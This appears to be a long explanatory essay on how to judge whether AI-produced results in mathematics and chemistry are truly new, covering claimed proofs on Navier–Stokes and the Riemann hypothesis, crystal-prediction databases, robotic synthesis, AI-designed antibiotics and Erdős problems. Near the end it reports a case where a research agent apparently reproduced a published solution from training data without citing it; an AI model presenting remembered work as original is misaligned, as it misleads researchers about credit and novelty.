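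The record of earlier attempts is unusually informative because it includes a proof that one family of methods could not work. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Terence Tao (2014) built a modified version of the equations that satisfies essentially the same basic estimates and the same energy law, but does blow up. He explained that those estimates alone therefore could not prove that real fluids stay smooth, so methods that relied only on them had a blind spot, much as a fuzzer does.

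Other mathematicians looked for a blowup instead. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* describes how Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen proved that one occurs in a fluid with a wall around it under the Euler equations, a simplified version that ignores internal friction. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years constructing blowups driven by an outside force.

In early September 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on the elliptic-curve record, and Tristan Buckmaster took that last approach further. They proved that a smooth force can cause a blowup in the Euler equations and in two other fluid models. Their strategy, inherited from earlier work, was to keep adding small, rapidly varying corrections to the flow and let the existing flow amplify each one until that correction dominates (Tao 2026). The proofs contained significant AI input,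 which they had spent weeks reworking, and they had to publish much earlier than planned.

Hours later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem itself. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), an internal model found it at a cost of millions of dollars in computing power. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI fully formalised the result in Lean. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts the argument that began at once over how to divide the credit between people and machines.

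The Lean proof can't settle that argument, and it may not match the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the two don't correspond. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, but anyone who studies the written version to learn how the model succeeded is reading a proof that Lean has not checked.

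In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They again used AI heavily and supplied a Lean proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says their paper is technically readable but needs a proper rewrite. Experts had expected that the strategy might work. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

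### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines and no paper

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts how many lie below a given number *x*. Below a million it predicts about 78,628, and there are 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, whose value at 5 was the subject of one of Epoch's problems. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part is exactly 1/2. Thousands of published results assume that this is true, according to Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

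Leading mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. In October 2026, OpenAI's mass release included work on a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot reports that Tao called this the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that a team of humans and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November.

He describes a search that he began and Claude finished. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the work from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the search. His published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* article that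 Torres summarises.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related hypothesis about curves in number systems with finitely many numbers. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial can have only a limited number of zeros, so the curve can't have many points. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero "many times over". The decisive idea, which Alpöge attributes to Claude, was to imitate this property with a very long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

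An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), explains the rest of the argument. The chains help show that, over long stretches of *x*, a certain weighted count of primes can't exceed its expected value by much more than √*x*. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the excess would be larger somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

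The only first-hand account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. But he admits, as Maier notes, that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. This makes his account more credible, because he is unlikely to have supplied those parts himself.

He released a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. He published no paper and chose not to release an ordinary-language version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

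Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. They first had to make sure that the formal theorem really was the Riemann hypothesis. This was easier than usual because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before there was a proof to tailor it to. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the other checks. Dozens of people compiled the archive. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib, in case the archive had redefined a term. Because a bug in Lean might have let a false proof through, volunteers also ran several separately written proof checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one. One of the independent checkers took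 less than half an hour to check the whole proof, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

A traditional proof of the same hypothesis, posted that day, shows how different this is from ordinary review. Alessandro Masullo wrote the 940-page draft without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after the draft went online, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

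Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the new proof from beginning to end. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI tools. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking claims but does not prove them, and for some steps it refers readers back to the Lean code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. This is less than half a percent of the original's length, so most of the original was evidently unnecessary. A second edition, meant for reading, has about 300,000 lines. Even that edition is code, and mathematicians still lacked a complete explanation in ordinary prose.

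### The invariant subspace problem: five pages

When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, meaning a smaller space inside the larger one that the rotation maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem concerns a Hilbert space where each point is an infinite list of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The problem is whether every linear rule that moves these points without stretching them by more than some fixed factor maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. To count, the subspace has to contain more than the zero point. The answer is yes for finite lists of two or more complex numbers.

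Mathematicians had worked on the infinite case since at least the 1950s. Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed rules with no invariant subspace, but in Banach spaces, a broader class where lengths need not behave as in ordinary geometry. In 2023 Enflo posted a preprint arguing that every such rule on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, "Five pages against a century of research", 2026). Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude model. Its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). By that account, people contributed much less to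 this result than Alpöge did to the Riemann proof.

The audit rebuilt Anthropic's Lean version from scratch and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. It also confirmed that the formal theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, which mattered because counterexamples in some other Banach spaces have been known for decades. One of the checkers, nanoda, checked about 57,000 definitions and theorems, including those from the library, compared with nearly 1.5 million for the original Riemann proof.

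The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, but a single example was enough to settle this problem. The argument is short enough for specialists to read in full, so they don't have to rely on Lean's verification. Generations of experts missed this short solution. Some of them may have been trying to prove the opposite, as Enflo was in 2023, an effort that could not have succeeded.

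### What does fame add as evidence?

The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes have a long published record of partial results, failed strategies and even proofs that certain strategies must fail, so neglect can't explain why a model was the first to solve them. Neglect is a more plausible explanation for a software flaw, where the earlier search may have been little more than a fuzzer that never reached the right code.

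But a problem's fame is only a rough measure of the effort spent on it. A problem with a fearsome reputation may, like the M23 problem, attract many admirers but few people willing to risk years on it. Experts' predictions are also an unreliable measure of difficulty. On 3 September, Tao (2026) described an AI solution to Navier–Stokes as increasingly realistic, five days before OpenAI announced one. He suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof came within weeks.

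A long record of attempts also helps the next searcher. The training data can't have contained a proof that nobody had written, but it probably contained much of what people had learned about the problem, including which approaches looked promising. The November result on Navier–Stokes followed one of those approaches. Human experts could read the same papers, so access to them doesn't by itself explain the success. But a famous problem tests something different from an obscure one, where a model has little earlier work to draw on.

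A bigger difficulty is that people pick out these successes afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes AI companies racing to solve famous problems, apparently with particular interest in P versus NP. This is another Millennium problem, still open, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Companies seldom publish failed attempts, so outsiders don't know how many other famous problems the same models tried and failed to solve, or how much those attempts cost.

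In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced, within hours of each other, proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979, a simpler relative of P versus NP. A single lucky run is a less likely explanation when two companies' models solve the same problem, but we can't learn anything from this shared success about the problems that both failed to solve.

The Millennium list offers a partial remedy, because the Clay Institute fixed it in 2000, before anyone could choose problems that suited AI. Humans working without AI had solved one of the seven problems by 2026. AI then helped to solve two of the remaining six in roughly three months, which is a striking rate even if the companies failed at all the others. But the companies were willing to spend millions of dollars and expert mathematicians' time on these problems, so the rate is a poor guide to how a model would do on an ordinary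 research question with an ordinary budget.

### Known techniques or new theory?

Epoch's July statement fits the Navier–Stokes results fairly well. Alpöge and Buckmaster's September proofs extended a programme that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had started, and Tao recognised the November strategy as an expected one. A known strategy can still be extremely hard to carry out. Experts had known roughly what to do for the unforced equations, but nobody had managed it.

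The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Its ingredients are largely familiar, and two of them, theta lifts and Stepanov's method, predate Claude. On a first look, Tao thought the proof used "the full power of modern developments" in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a body of work that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

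But nobody is on record as having combined the known techniques in this way, and specialists say the proof contains new ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain those ideas, and two number theorists have already discussed what further research they might make possible. "Applying known techniques" therefore understates the Riemann proof, but it doesn't follow that Claude developed a new theory, which was the step Epoch said was missing. A new theory would supply concepts that mathematicians could use on other problems, and they can't judge whether the proof does this until somebody has extracted its ideas from the code.

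Few human proofs would meet Epoch's standard either. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by finding a new way to connect theories that other people had built, and mathematicians rightly regard his proof as one of the great achievements of the twentieth century. If the Riemann proof turns out to be similar, AI will have done what the best mathematicians usually do, but not the rarer thing Epoch was asking about.

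At five pages, the invariant subspace paper is probably too short to develop a new theory, but it could contain a new construction that others can reuse. Readers can check this directly, which is harder when a company publishes many results at once. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty in its October release, which spread 372 results over 719 files without proper attribution. Readers of those files can learn that a result is true but may still have to work out how much of the argument is new.

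## Have AI searches found new compounds in well-explored chemistry?

In chemistry, it can be hard to establish that a find is new. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that people have made, has about 200,000 entries but does not record failed attempts. A combination of elements may be missing because nobody tried it, or because several laboratories tried it, got a mixture of known compounds and published nothing.

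OSS-Fuzz's coverage reports show which code has been tested, including code where nothing crashed. Chemistry has no equivalent record, so researchers tend to judge how well explored an area is by what people have found in it. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) presents a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. Its developers sorted 27 combinations of elements into "well explored", "partially explored" and "not explored" according to how many low-energy structures their data already contained. By that measure, a combination that chemists have tried repeatedly without success counts as unexplored. For the well-explored combinations, the developers removed the known structures from the training data and checked whether the model could rediscover them. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't show whether the model can find structures that weren't already known.

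Most possible compounds lie outside any area that people have explored. One antibiotic project searched 46 billion molecules, far more than chemists have ever made. Almost any molecule picked from a set that large is new, so the hard part is finding one that works and isn't a slight variation on something known.

### GNoME's 380,000 predicted crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published the predictions of GNoME, a machine-learning system that searches for stable crystals. In this kind of work, a crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has a lower energy. The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull. A stable crystal's margin of stability is how far its energy lies below that of the lowest-energy competing mixture. The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate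 quantum-mechanical calculation, and GNoME's models guide the search towards promising candidates.

Before GNoME, calculations had identified about 48,000 stable crystals, according to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). GNoME added 2.2 million structures below the previous convex hull and listed 384,870 of them as stable. Its developers called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

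In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), drew ten of the 384,870 entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. Usually the elements differed a little. One entry, for instance, had strontium and thulium where the known crystal has calcium. The sample is small, and if a quarter of the database had new structures, ten random draws would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. But the result does rule out a database of mostly new structures.

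They also compared the symmetry of all of GNoME's predictions with that of real crystals. The four most common symmetry types among the predictions account for about a third of them, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for about 1 percent of the entries. A further 11 percent or so of the predictions contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium.

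Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. But they thought the overall compositions were credible and the underlying approach was sound, and they expected the list to contain some striking compounds. Their main complaint was that GNoME had put elements in separate places in the crystal when in reality those elements would share places.

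### How a known crystal comes to look new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, trace this mistake through many examples. One is an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, Mg₃NiO₄:

1. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they mix in any proportion. In the mixture, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy the metal sites at random. Crystallographers call this disorder and record a single kind of site that is, say, three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel.
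2. A standard DFT calculation can't handle three-quarters of an atom. The Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, therefore lists Mg₃NiO₄ as an ordered crystal, in which each magnesium and each nickel atom has a fixed place.
3. The calculation describes the crystal at absolute zero. It leaves out entropy, the advantage that random arrangements gain at high temperature because there are so many of them.
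4. The ordered version has a different symmetry from the disordered one, so a search of the known crystals turns up no match and the compound counts as new.
5. A laboratory heats the ingredients in a furnace and gets the familiar disordered mixture.
6. The laboratory shines X-rays on the powder and records the angles at which they scatter strongly. The two versions give very similar patterns. If the software asks only whether the target roughly fits, it reports a success.

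For Mg₃NiO₄, the data were good enough to show the error. Ordering would have produced an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, and the sample had none. The spacing of its atoms also fits a random mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. The sample's width is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel.

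The extra peaks are often too faint to see. Atoms scatter X-rays according to how many electrons they have, and neighbours in the periodic table differ by only one. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that, for iron and cobalt, the peaks that would reveal ordering reach at most 0.04 percent of the height of the strongest peak. In such cases, an ordinary X-ray measurement can't show whether the sample is the new compound or the old one.

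### The A-Lab's robot chemist

The Mg₃NiO₄ sample came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperature. Robots mix and heat the powders, and other models interpret the X-ray patterns. In November 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

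Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the compounds the A-Lab reported as discoveries was new. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. Twenty-four samples showed no evidence of the ordering that would have distinguished the compound from a known disordered one. In 18, the fit to the X-ray data was too poor to support a conclusion. In eight, the developers had checked the sample against a different structure from the one predicted, and three compounds were already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. Five of the supposed discoveries were versions of lead-antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

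The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. But they didn't need to identify every sample, because anyone who announces a new compound has to show that known ones can't explain the evidence.

The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, conceded part of the criticism in *Author Correction* (2026), explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound, an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron, because it had been in the training data by mistake, which is contamination in the ordinary sense.

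The two sides still disagree, partly about what counts as a success. The corrected paper by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, accepts either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so a known disordered mixture can count. Under that rule, the A-Lab's results are fairly good evidence that a robot can work out how to make compounds whose recipes it has not seen, since 30 percent of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target. They are not evidence that the robot found anything chemists had missed.

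### MatterGen's showcase compound

The MatterGen team published its results in *Nature* in January 2025. To show that the model's designs worked in practice, the team had made one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium that was supposed to be very hard to compress. The team reported that the sample was disordered but still presented the compound as new.

Juelsholt (2026) reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that chemists had described nearly the same oxide in 1971 and solved its structure a year later. The two structures look different on paper because the groups described the repeating unit in different orientations, but after a 90-degree rotation the atoms coincide to within measurement error. The old compound was in the data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and the training data also contained three ordered versions of it. The check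 missed the compound in its other form, much as checks for duplicates can miss reworded benchmark questions.

The developers had tried to prevent this failure. Their procedure already included a step for matching ordered structures to disordered ones, according to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), which treats the failure as a sign that disorder remains a hard problem for generative models.

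MatterGen proposed one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, while the known oxide has equal numbers. The team might argue that nobody had reported this exact composition, but the metals mix over a wide range of proportions, so a new ratio is easy to propose. Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray data and estimated that the sample was 43 percent tantalum and 57 percent chromium, closer to the known oxide than to the prediction. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. The known oxide is also slightly harder to compress, at 181 gigapascals against 169.

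Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, and acknowledges that the composition needs a new measurement. The only previously reported compounds Juelsholt could identify among the model's other public predictions were some iron oxides, which the team itself had flagged as probably disordered. The case therefore shows that the novelty check can fail, but doesn't establish how often it does.

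### A stricter test of 34 predictions

Di Gianluca and colleagues, physicists at the University of Florida, came closer to measuring how often predictions come true. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds listed in the Materials Project and two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria, by melting the elements together with an electric arc, then X-rayed the results. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. The databases consist largely of DFT calculations, though machine learning has helped to expand Alexandria, so the study tests the calculations behind AI searches more than it tests any one AI system.

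Eight of the 34 compounds formed, either in the predicted structure or in a close alternative. Three of the eight were already in the literature, including one that was in the ICSD but that the Materials Project had labelled "theoretical". Three others met the strict standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The remaining two were borderline, because a 1974 study had listed the composition of one without giving its structure, and the other belonged to a known family. Of the 26 failures, ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted structure, and most of the rest separated into several substances.

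Few other groups have tested lists of predictions, and their results vary widely. The table includes the results of three, the Gautier, Narayan and Prein groups, as Di Gianluca and colleagues describe them.

| Test | Targets tried | Formed | New compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | at most 1 |
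| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36, some partly disordered | none, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The best result came from a narrow search that relied on chemists' knowledge. Gautier and colleagues considered only compounds of three elements in equal amounts with 18 outer electrons in total, a family in which chemists have a good sense of what is stable. They also calculated each candidate's stability against competing materials themselves instead of taking it from a public database. Their purest products were predicted to be stable by at least 0.13 electronvolts per atom, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in Florida.

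Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest selecting targets that have a low predicted chance of disorder, lie below the hull in OQMD and have no vibrations that would make the crystal fall apart. Eight of the 11 targets that met all three criteria formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team has tried these criteria together only on the results they drew them from, so the criteria still need to be tested on new targets.

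As far as anyone can tell, none of the three new compounds came from a heavily searched area. Each belongs to a combination of elements for which the literature had recorded only one three-element compound. Perhaps many chemists had tried and failed to make a second, but more likely few had tried. The finds are real and new, but they can't show that the predictions did better than earlier searchers.

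### A new drug molecule next to an old one

Disorder is rarely a problem for drug designers, because a molecule has a definite number of each kind of atom in definite positions. They have trouble deciding how different a molecule must be from known ones to count as new.

In 2019 Insilico Medicine and its collaborators reported using a generative model to design a molecule that blocks DDR1, a protein linked to fibrosis, the scarring of organs. Walters, a computational chemist, compared the molecule with marketed drugs in *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics* (2019). One common measure of similarity is the number of small structural features two molecules share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two molecules have 40 and 50 features and share 30, their similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5. Another method is to find the largest connected piece that both molecules contain.

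Ponatinib was the closest drug by the second method. Its makers developed it to block a different protein, but it also blocks DDR1, at a concentration of 9 nanomolar according to the notebook behind the analysis. A 2013 paper had already reported the effects of many ponatinib variants on DDR1. So the AI's molecule was new, but it resembled a drug with the same effect. Walters and Murcko made this comparison in a journal article, *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry* (2020), and the molecule's designers published a reply. Both critics had ties to another drug company, Relay Therapeutics, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

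Resembling ponatinib doesn't make the DDR1 molecule a bad drug. Medicinal chemists often start from a known drug and modify it. CAS, which catalogues chemical substances, argues that AI-designed molecules should be judged by the same standards as human ones. In one set of AI-designed drug candidates it analysed, 78 percent of the example molecules shared their shape with approved drugs, and it thought medicinal chemists would probably have found these candidates by ordinary means. Chemists who studied ponatinib had already done much of the work that led to the DDR1 molecule.

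### Antibiotics designed by AI

Antibiotics are a better test, because people have hunted for them for decades and bacteria keep becoming resistant to the old ones. Stokes and colleagues had an early success with halicin, which they found by training a model on how 2,335 compounds affected the growth of *E. coli*. According to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, halicin was structurally distant from known antibiotics. But chemists had already made it for another purpose, so the discovery was that it kills bacteria, rather than the compound itself.

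More recent models design the molecules themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery* recounts work by Krishnan and colleagues in which models generated more than 36 million candidates. Only 24 reached laboratory tests, and seven of those killed bacteria selectively. One of them, NG1, reduced gonorrhoea infections in mice. The review describes the two best compounds as new types of structure rather than derivatives of existing gonorrhoea drugs.

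*SyntheMol-RL*, from 2026, describes a model that searched the 46 billion molecules mentioned earlier for ones that would dissolve in water and kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections. The model considered only molecules that chemists could make easily, since unrestricted models often propose ones that are "impractical or impossible to synthesize", according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*. The team made 79 molecules that were not in the training data. Thirteen were potent in laboratory dishes, and seven of these also passed filters that compared their structures with known antibiotics. One of the seven, synthecin, worked against infected wounds in mice.

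Almost half of the potent molecules therefore looked too much like existing antibiotics, even though none was in the training data. Without the check for similarity, the count of "new and active" compounds would have been nearly twice as high. Seven in 79 is still a respectable yield, but it's hard to tell how much better the model did than older methods, because its reported advantage over an earlier version and a rival AI method is in predicted properties, not laboratory results.

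For peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, researchers can measure similarity as the share of positions at which two chains match. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* describes a model whose peptides matched known ones at about 35% of positions. The model generated 104 peptides, a second model predicted that 26 would be potent, and the three that researchers tested all worked. Because those three were hand-picked, their success is little evidence about the other 101. No measure of similarity has a natural cut-off, since a small change to a molecule can destroy its effect and a large one can leave the active part untouched.

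### Dereplication, an older answer

Long before AI, natural-product chemists, who look for useful substances in living things, had apparent discoveries turn out to be known compounds. They found streptomycin and many other antibiotics by growing soil bacteria and testing whether the extracts killed germs. But different bacteria often make the same antibiotic, so as more antibiotics became known, a larger share of the promising extracts contained one of them. Purifying the active substance and working out its structure can take months, so chemists needed to recognise known compounds early, a process they call dereplication.

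The chemist separates the extract into portions and finds which one kills bacteria. A mass spectrometer then weighs the molecules in that portion and the fragments they break into, and other instruments record how they absorb light. The chemist compares these measurements with a library of known compounds and drops the extract if one matches. Testing the extract on bacteria that resist a known antibiotic also helps. If the bacteria survive, the extract probably contains that antibiotic or a close relative.

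Dereplication means comparing the actual sample with known substances before announcing a discovery. The A-Lab's developers had instead compared a predicted structure with a database, then checked whether the sample fitted the prediction. Leeman and colleagues recommend a method much closer to dereplication, in which researchers list the known compounds that could plausibly form from the same ingredients and conclude that a compound is new only if those compounds can't explain the measurements. The comparison is only as reliable as the library of known compounds. The Florida team found the earlier reports of three of its compounds only when it later searched the literature more thoroughly.

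### Predicted, made and useful

A new compound has to pass more checks than a memory error does. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between a computed candidate, a synthesis someone has carried out, and a product whose identity has been confirmed by experiment.

Researchers check a prediction with another calculation, and different calculations can give conflicting results. Of the 31 Florida targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one database and unstable according to another. A prediction can therefore meet the standards of the program that made it and still describe a compound that will never form.

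After making a sample, chemists still have to identify it. To tell apart elements with similar numbers of electrons, they may need to scatter neutrons from the sample instead of X-rays. A measurement of the sample's overall composition can also mislead if it contains several substances. The A-Lab aimed for samples in which the target compound made up more than half, while chemists reporting a new compound normally try to make it as pure as they can.

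Even a confirmed new compound may have no use. Cheetham and Seshadri reserve the word "material" for a compound that does something, so they wrote that GNoME had reported only proposed compounds and no new materials. GNoME's developers suggested using a few as solid electrolytes, the part of a battery that carries lithium ions. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that many of these contain ingredients that let the ions through easily but break down at a battery's voltage.

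A substance can also be useful without being new, like the tantalum-chromium oxide. Synthecin is both new and active in an animal, which puts it ahead of any of the new crystals. Many drugs that cure mice don't prove safe and effective in people, and synthecin would still have to do so to become a medicine.

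## How is it established that a find is new?

A correct answer to an open question can already be known. MatterGen's developers announced an oxide that chemists had described half a century earlier, and similar problems have occurred in mathematics, biology and security research. Somebody may have published the answer where nobody thought to look, or found it and never published it. The target itself may contain a strong hint. An answer can also be new only because somebody misstated the question.

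### Published solutions to "unsolved" problems

Erdős scattered his problems across more than 1,500 papers and many other sources, and Bloom collects them on a website. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open, according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and its answer mentioned an existing reference. He and Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to look for other lost solutions, Scientific American reports.

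eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that in October Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

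Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, complained that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, since the model's reply to Sawhney was explicitly a pointer to a reference. Weil made the claim of originality. In their own account, published in November, Sawhney and Sellke state that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems, and that the partial progress it reported on ten more was also in the literature. This was useful, since mathematicians had wasted effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved.

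The confusion came from the word "open". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom as saying that on his site it means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". The label therefore shows that somebody looked for a published solution and found none, not that anybody tried to solve the problem. It is weak evidence that nobody knew the answer, and almost no evidence that able people had tried and failed.

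### Google DeepMind's search of 700 problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes. Aletheia first checked its own proofs and discarded most of them. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the problem at hand, then cut the rest to 27 candidates, which experts examined closely.

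| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Correct answers with no known earlier solution | 4 |

Aletheia itself identified five of the nine old answers as already published. It worked out the other four on its own, as far as its logs show, and people later found the earlier solutions. Of the four answers that were new, two settle only one part of a problem with several parts.

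Four new results from 700 questions can't be read as an ordinary success rate, because the team had no time to mark the 488 answers that Aletheia had rejected, some of which may have been right, and many of the questions turned out to be ambiguous or misworded. But the table shows how much a headline figure depends on which answers are counted. A company that announced all 63 technically correct answers as discoveries would have overstated its number of new results about sixteenfold.

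The team spent longer finding out whether the solutions already existed than checking the proofs, which it had expected to be the hard part. At one point it counted nine new solutions, but that number fell as the team read more, again when outside experts saw the solutions privately, and again after publication. No solution was dropped from the count because of a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives an earlier count of five new answers and eight old ones.

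The last solution to be ruled out as new was for problem 935, which concerns numbers whose prime factors are repeated. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's construction was the same as one he had posted on 20 November, about two weeks before the run, in a comment on a different problem. His comment was too recent to be in the model's training data, and according to the logs, Aletheia never opened that page. Aletheia therefore found a known construction that it could not have memorised. This is a fair test of ability, but only of modest ability, because Feng and colleagues rate the argument as a graduate student's exercise.

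Aletheia's answer to Problem 1089 is more suspicious. The problem is to find how many points in a space of many dimensions are enough to force at least *n* different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had solved it in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia's logs contain no record of it opening that paper, but the sequel appears in them many times. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without recognizing or citing the source.

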